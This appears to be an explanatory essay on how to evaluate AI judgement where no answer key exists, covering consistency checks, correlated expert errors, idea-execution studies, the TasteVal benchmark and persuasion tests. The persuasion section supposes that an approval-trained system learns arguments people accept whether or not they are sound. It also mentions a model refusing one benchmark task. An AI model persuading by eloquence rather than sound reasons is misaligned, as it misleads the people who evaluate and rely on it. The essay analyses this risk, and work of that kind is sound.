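*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures how inconsistent a model's probabilities are by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against them. In one case, a model gave a 40.00 per cent chance that a share's return would fall in one range, 38.33 per cent for the next range, and 81.67 per cent for the two ranges together. The first two add up to only 78.33 per cent, so a gambler who bought those bets and sold the third would profit whatever happened. Andrews and Sarkar distinguish consistency from accuracy with the example of a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150 per cent, and is still perfectly consistent.

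Consistency can still be a useful clue to accuracy. When Andrews and Sarkar ranked 15 models by consistency and by the accuracy of their forecasts, the rankings correlated at 0.91. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) also found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, but the strength of the relationship depended on the check. On one set of questions, consistency with a rule about conditional probabilities correlated with accuracy at 0.92. On another set, forecasters that broke the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100 per cent were, if anything, slightly more accurate.

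Paleka and colleagues then built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to fit together. It became more consistent on the rules it had adjusted for, but not reliably on other rules, and its accuracy did not reliably improve. Consistency can rise without accuracy because a forecaster that answers 50 per cent to every question passes several of the checks. Training a system to be consistent may therefore weaken or remove the link between consistency and accuracy, which is the reason for measuring consistency. In a field without outcomes, nobody would notice, since there is no accuracy score for comparison. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) also reports that larger models are sometimes less consistent and warns against concluding that they reason worse.

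Repeating a question in different forms has the same weakness. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions with known answers, then repeated the questions with changes such as rewording, translation or reordered options. Each case in the table is one question with one kind of change.

| | Correct | Wrong | Share wrong |
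|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent answers | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent answers | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Inconsistent answers were almost six times as likely to be wrong as consistent ones, so the test is informative. But most answers were consistent, and they included 60 per cent of all errors. In more than three-quarters of these errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version. Asking a second model helped less than it would have if the two models had failed independently. They shared 282 errors on the 4,264 items that both answered, compared with about 45 expected from independent failures.

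### Agreement and disagreement between judges

Agreement between two judges doesn't show that either is accurate, but disagreement can limit their average accuracy. Suppose two examiners pass or fail 100 essays and disagree about 20 of them. If each essay has a correct verdict, exactly one examiner is wrong about each of the 20, so their average accuracy can't exceed 90 per cent. If they agree about all 100, their accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

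*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) develops this reasoning for tests with several possible answers. Corrada-Emmanuel wants researchers who build an answer key from the votes of disagreeing experts to report how accurate those experts could have been, given how they answered. This would be more informative than reporting only that they agreed 80 per cent of the time, which sounds good whatever the task.

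The calculation assumes that a correct answer key exists. Corrada-Emmanuel accepts that there may not be one, and this may be the case when critics hold different standards.

### Experts who agreed and were wrong

Some judgements that look like matters of taste can eventually be checked against a result. In an A/B test, a company shows each visitor one of two versions of a web page at random and counts how many buy something or sign up. Designers have strong views about which version will win. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026), 15 practitioners, each with at least two years' experience of running A/B tests, predicted the winners of 50 real tests from screenshots.

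The 15 experts' predictions agreed well with each other, with an average kappa of 0.53 between pairs, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their kappa with the real results was −0.03. They were right 48.5 per cent of the time and did no better when they felt confident. A majority vote of all 15 picked the winner in 24 of the 50 tests.

Voting didn't help because the experts made the same mistakes. Their judgements of each item correlated at about 0.54, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent judges:

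15 / (1 + 14 × 0.54) ≈ 1.8

A panel of 15 therefore provided about as much independent information as two people. A system that always gave this panel's majority answer would agree with the experts more than they agreed with one another and have a high rater equivalence, but it would be useless for choosing web pages.

The study has serious limits. With only 50 items, the 95 per cent interval for kappa runs from −0.24 to 0.17, or an accuracy of 38 to 59 per cent, so the experts may have had a little skill. They saw screenshots without the customer knowledge they would have at work. New versions won half the tests in the sample by design, but about three-quarters of the decided tests in the full catalogue, so a sensible habit of favouring the new version would not have improved the experts' accuracy. Dooskin calls the result exploratory. His company, Squoosh, sells AI predictions of this kind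 and benefits if human experts look poor, a conflict of interest the paper declares.

The company's own AI judges were not much better. Two Gemini models agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.74, but each agreed with the recorded winners at only about 0.2. Those records were themselves partly opinion. When Dooskin recalculated the statistics, 44 per cent of the "winners" came from tests whose results could easily have been due to chance. The main AI judge agreed with those doubtful labels slightly more than with the sound ones, perhaps because its judgements reflected the same beliefs about good design that the catalogue's compilers held.

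The experiment shows that experienced people can agree closely on a judgement and feel confident about it, yet have no detectable ability to get it right. It doesn't show that literary critics share baseless beliefs, because people can also agree because they are right, as chess masters often do about a position. Without results like the experiment's, critics can't find out whether they are more like the chess masters or the web designers.

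### The same ideas before and after the work

Carrying out a proposal and judging the result can also provide more evidence. In an earlier study, experts in language technology rated an AI system's research ideas above those of human researchers. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI's ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each researcher received a random idea within a chosen topic, spent about 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. Other experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

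| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before and after | AI ideas, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91, 4.90 | 5.78, 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40, 4.48 | 5.65, 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83, 4.78 | 6.00, 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60, 3.97 | 5.38, 3.41 |

The AI's ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure beforehand and lower on every measure afterwards. Their scores fell by significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures, which is good evidence that the first reviews overrated the AI's ideas relative to the human ones. The evidence that the human ideas were better is weaker. When each idea is counted once, the final differences could be due to chance. They are statistically significant on most measures when each review is counted separately, but four or five people reviewed each paper, and reviews of the same paper are not independent evidence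 about ideas in general.

People who carried out human ideas also spent longer on them, an average of 113 hours compared with 94 for AI ideas. The extra time could have helped the human ideas, although reviewers thought the two groups had followed their ideas equally faithfully and written equally good code. The AI system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the study is a poor guide to the quality of current models' ideas. It is now more useful for its finding about evaluation. Scores given before the work were only weakly related to scores given after it, and in most cases this was true of human ideas as well as the AI's.

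The final scores were still expert opinions, but they deserve more weight than the first ones because the reviewers could see whether a method had worked in experiments instead of guessing. Similarly, a publisher could commission the novels that two outlines describe. Editors would then have more evidence, such as which plot collapsed halfway through, but they would still have to judge the novels without an answer key.

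*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares the overall distribution of AI ideas with that of ideas people have turned into papers. This comparison can show that a system neglects whole areas of research, but not that its ideas are better than researchers' ideas, because either better or worse ideas could make the distributions differ.

### Turning taste into something measurable

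Researchers often say a colleague has good taste when, roughly, she knows which problems and experiments are worth her time. TasteVal, the benchmark by Jaffe and Sherburn, measures part of this ability with an outcome instead of opinions. The outcome is the computing time someone needs to reach a given score on an AI research task. If the best human attempt reaches the score after 20 hours on a graphics processor and a model reaches it after 10, the model has a "compute multiplier" of 2 and so, by the benchmark's definition, twice the experimental taste.

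The person or model under test decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate AI system, the same one in every run, writes the code, so programming skill gives no advantage. Each of the eight tasks has a limit of 40 hours of processor time. The 24 human experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and each spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field before starting. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

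Claude Opus 5.5 had a compute multiplier of 2.30, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The model refused one of the eight tasks, but its multiplier was still 2.25 when everyone was scored on only the other seven. This is unusually direct evidence that a system has exceeded experts at what people call taste, because the scores come from tests of the finished work rather than from anyone's preferences.

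Most of the interval's width comes from differences between tasks, and there were only eight tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn say they are more confident in the upward trend across models than in any single model's figure. The human baseline for each task is the best of only about three attempts on average, so a larger panel would probably have set a higher baseline.

The definition also leaves out much of what researchers mean by taste. Jaffe and Sherburn themselves include the ability to pick interesting problems, but TasteVal does not test this because it supplies both the problem and the score to improve. When they hid how the work would be scored on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks the drop could be chance, and the experts never attempted this version, but the result fits the idea that deciding what counts as progress is a substantial part of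 good judgement.

An AI system classified 540 of the models' chosen solutions and found none with a component that was new to the research literature, nor did it find any among the human solutions. The benchmark therefore mainly compares how well people and models choose, combine and adapt known methods when a quick and reliable score can guide them. It does not test how well they choose problems, so a researcher who reached every target quickly would score very well even if they always chose dull problems in their own work.

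Jaffe and Sherburn contrast their benchmark with TASTE, by Baig and colleagues (2026), which scores research judgement against experts' preferences. Preferences can cover the choice of problem, since experts have opinions about which problems matter. But a system that recognised the importance of a problem before the experts did would score lower for it. Preferences cover more of taste than an outcome does, but an evaluator who relies on them cannot recognise a system that has surpassed the experts.

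Evaluators could apply TasteVal's approach to some professional writing. For example, they could count how many drafts a medical editor needs before patients can answer ten questions about a leaflet. A system that needed half as many drafts would be better by a named standard, which is one of the coherent ways to exceed experts. The count would not show whether the leaflet frightened people or whether the ten questions were the right ones.

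### Changing experts' minds

Where no outcome is available, a system's judgement could be tested by whether its explanations persuade experts who disagree. Suppose a system calls a neglected novel a masterpiece, and six of ten critics who disagreed change their minds after reading its reasons. This looks like better evidence than a blind preference, because the critics initially held the opposite view and changed it knowing the system's reasons.

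How much it proves depends on how easily the system could have persuaded them of something false. Goldman's ratio for weighing an expert's agreement applies here too:

P(critic is persuaded | verdict is right) / P(critic is persuaded | verdict is wrong)

A plain writer might persuade 30 per cent of critics when right and 5 per cent when wrong, a ratio of 6. If an eloquent writer persuades 80 per cent when right and 60 per cent when wrong, the ratio is only 1.3. The eloquent writer persuades more critics, but each conversion is much weaker evidence that the writer is right. A system trained on people's approval may well learn to write like the eloquent writer, because it is rewarded for arguments that people accept, whether or not they are sound.

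Nobody can measure these two probabilities in criticism, because that would require a list of right and wrong verdicts. But an evaluator can ask the same system to argue the opposite case to a similar group of critics. If it persuades 60 per cent of the doubters that the novel is a masterpiece and 60 per cent of the admirers that it is a failure, the results show only that it is persuasive. If it persuades 60 per cent of the doubters but only 10 per cent of the admirers, there may be more to be said for the novel than against it. The system might just be better at writing praise, though, so the evaluator should repeat the test with human advocates or another model.

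It also matters whether critics can check the system's reasons. If the system points out that the narrator's dates can't be true, critics can look up the dates in the text, and their new reading then rests on the book rather than on the system's prose style. If the system just urges them to find the ending profound, they have nothing to check. But the dates, like the key in Hume's wine cask, only establish a fact, and they don't settle whether that fact makes the novel better.

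Reasons can also change a critic's standard. A lawyer who has always valued completeness may read a good defence of brevity and start preferring shorter briefs. She now agrees with the system, but she hasn't discovered a mistake in her earlier judgements, which were correct by her old standard. Whether people call this progress or a change of fashion will depend on whether they think brevity is the better standard. Asking her to judge the same briefs again by her old standard would at least show whether she had misapplied it.

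Experts who refuse to change their minds don't prove much either, since few NeurIPS reviewers changed theirs even when an equally qualified committee disagreed. An evaluator who wants to know what experts think on reflection should collect their first verdicts in private, show them the best arguments on both sides, written in a similar style, and ask them again some months later, before they have talked to one another. If they moved towards the system's verdict much more often than away from it, and could point to what they had missed, that would be strong evidence by the standards of criticism. It would not rule out a bias shared by all the experts that happens to favour one side's arguments.
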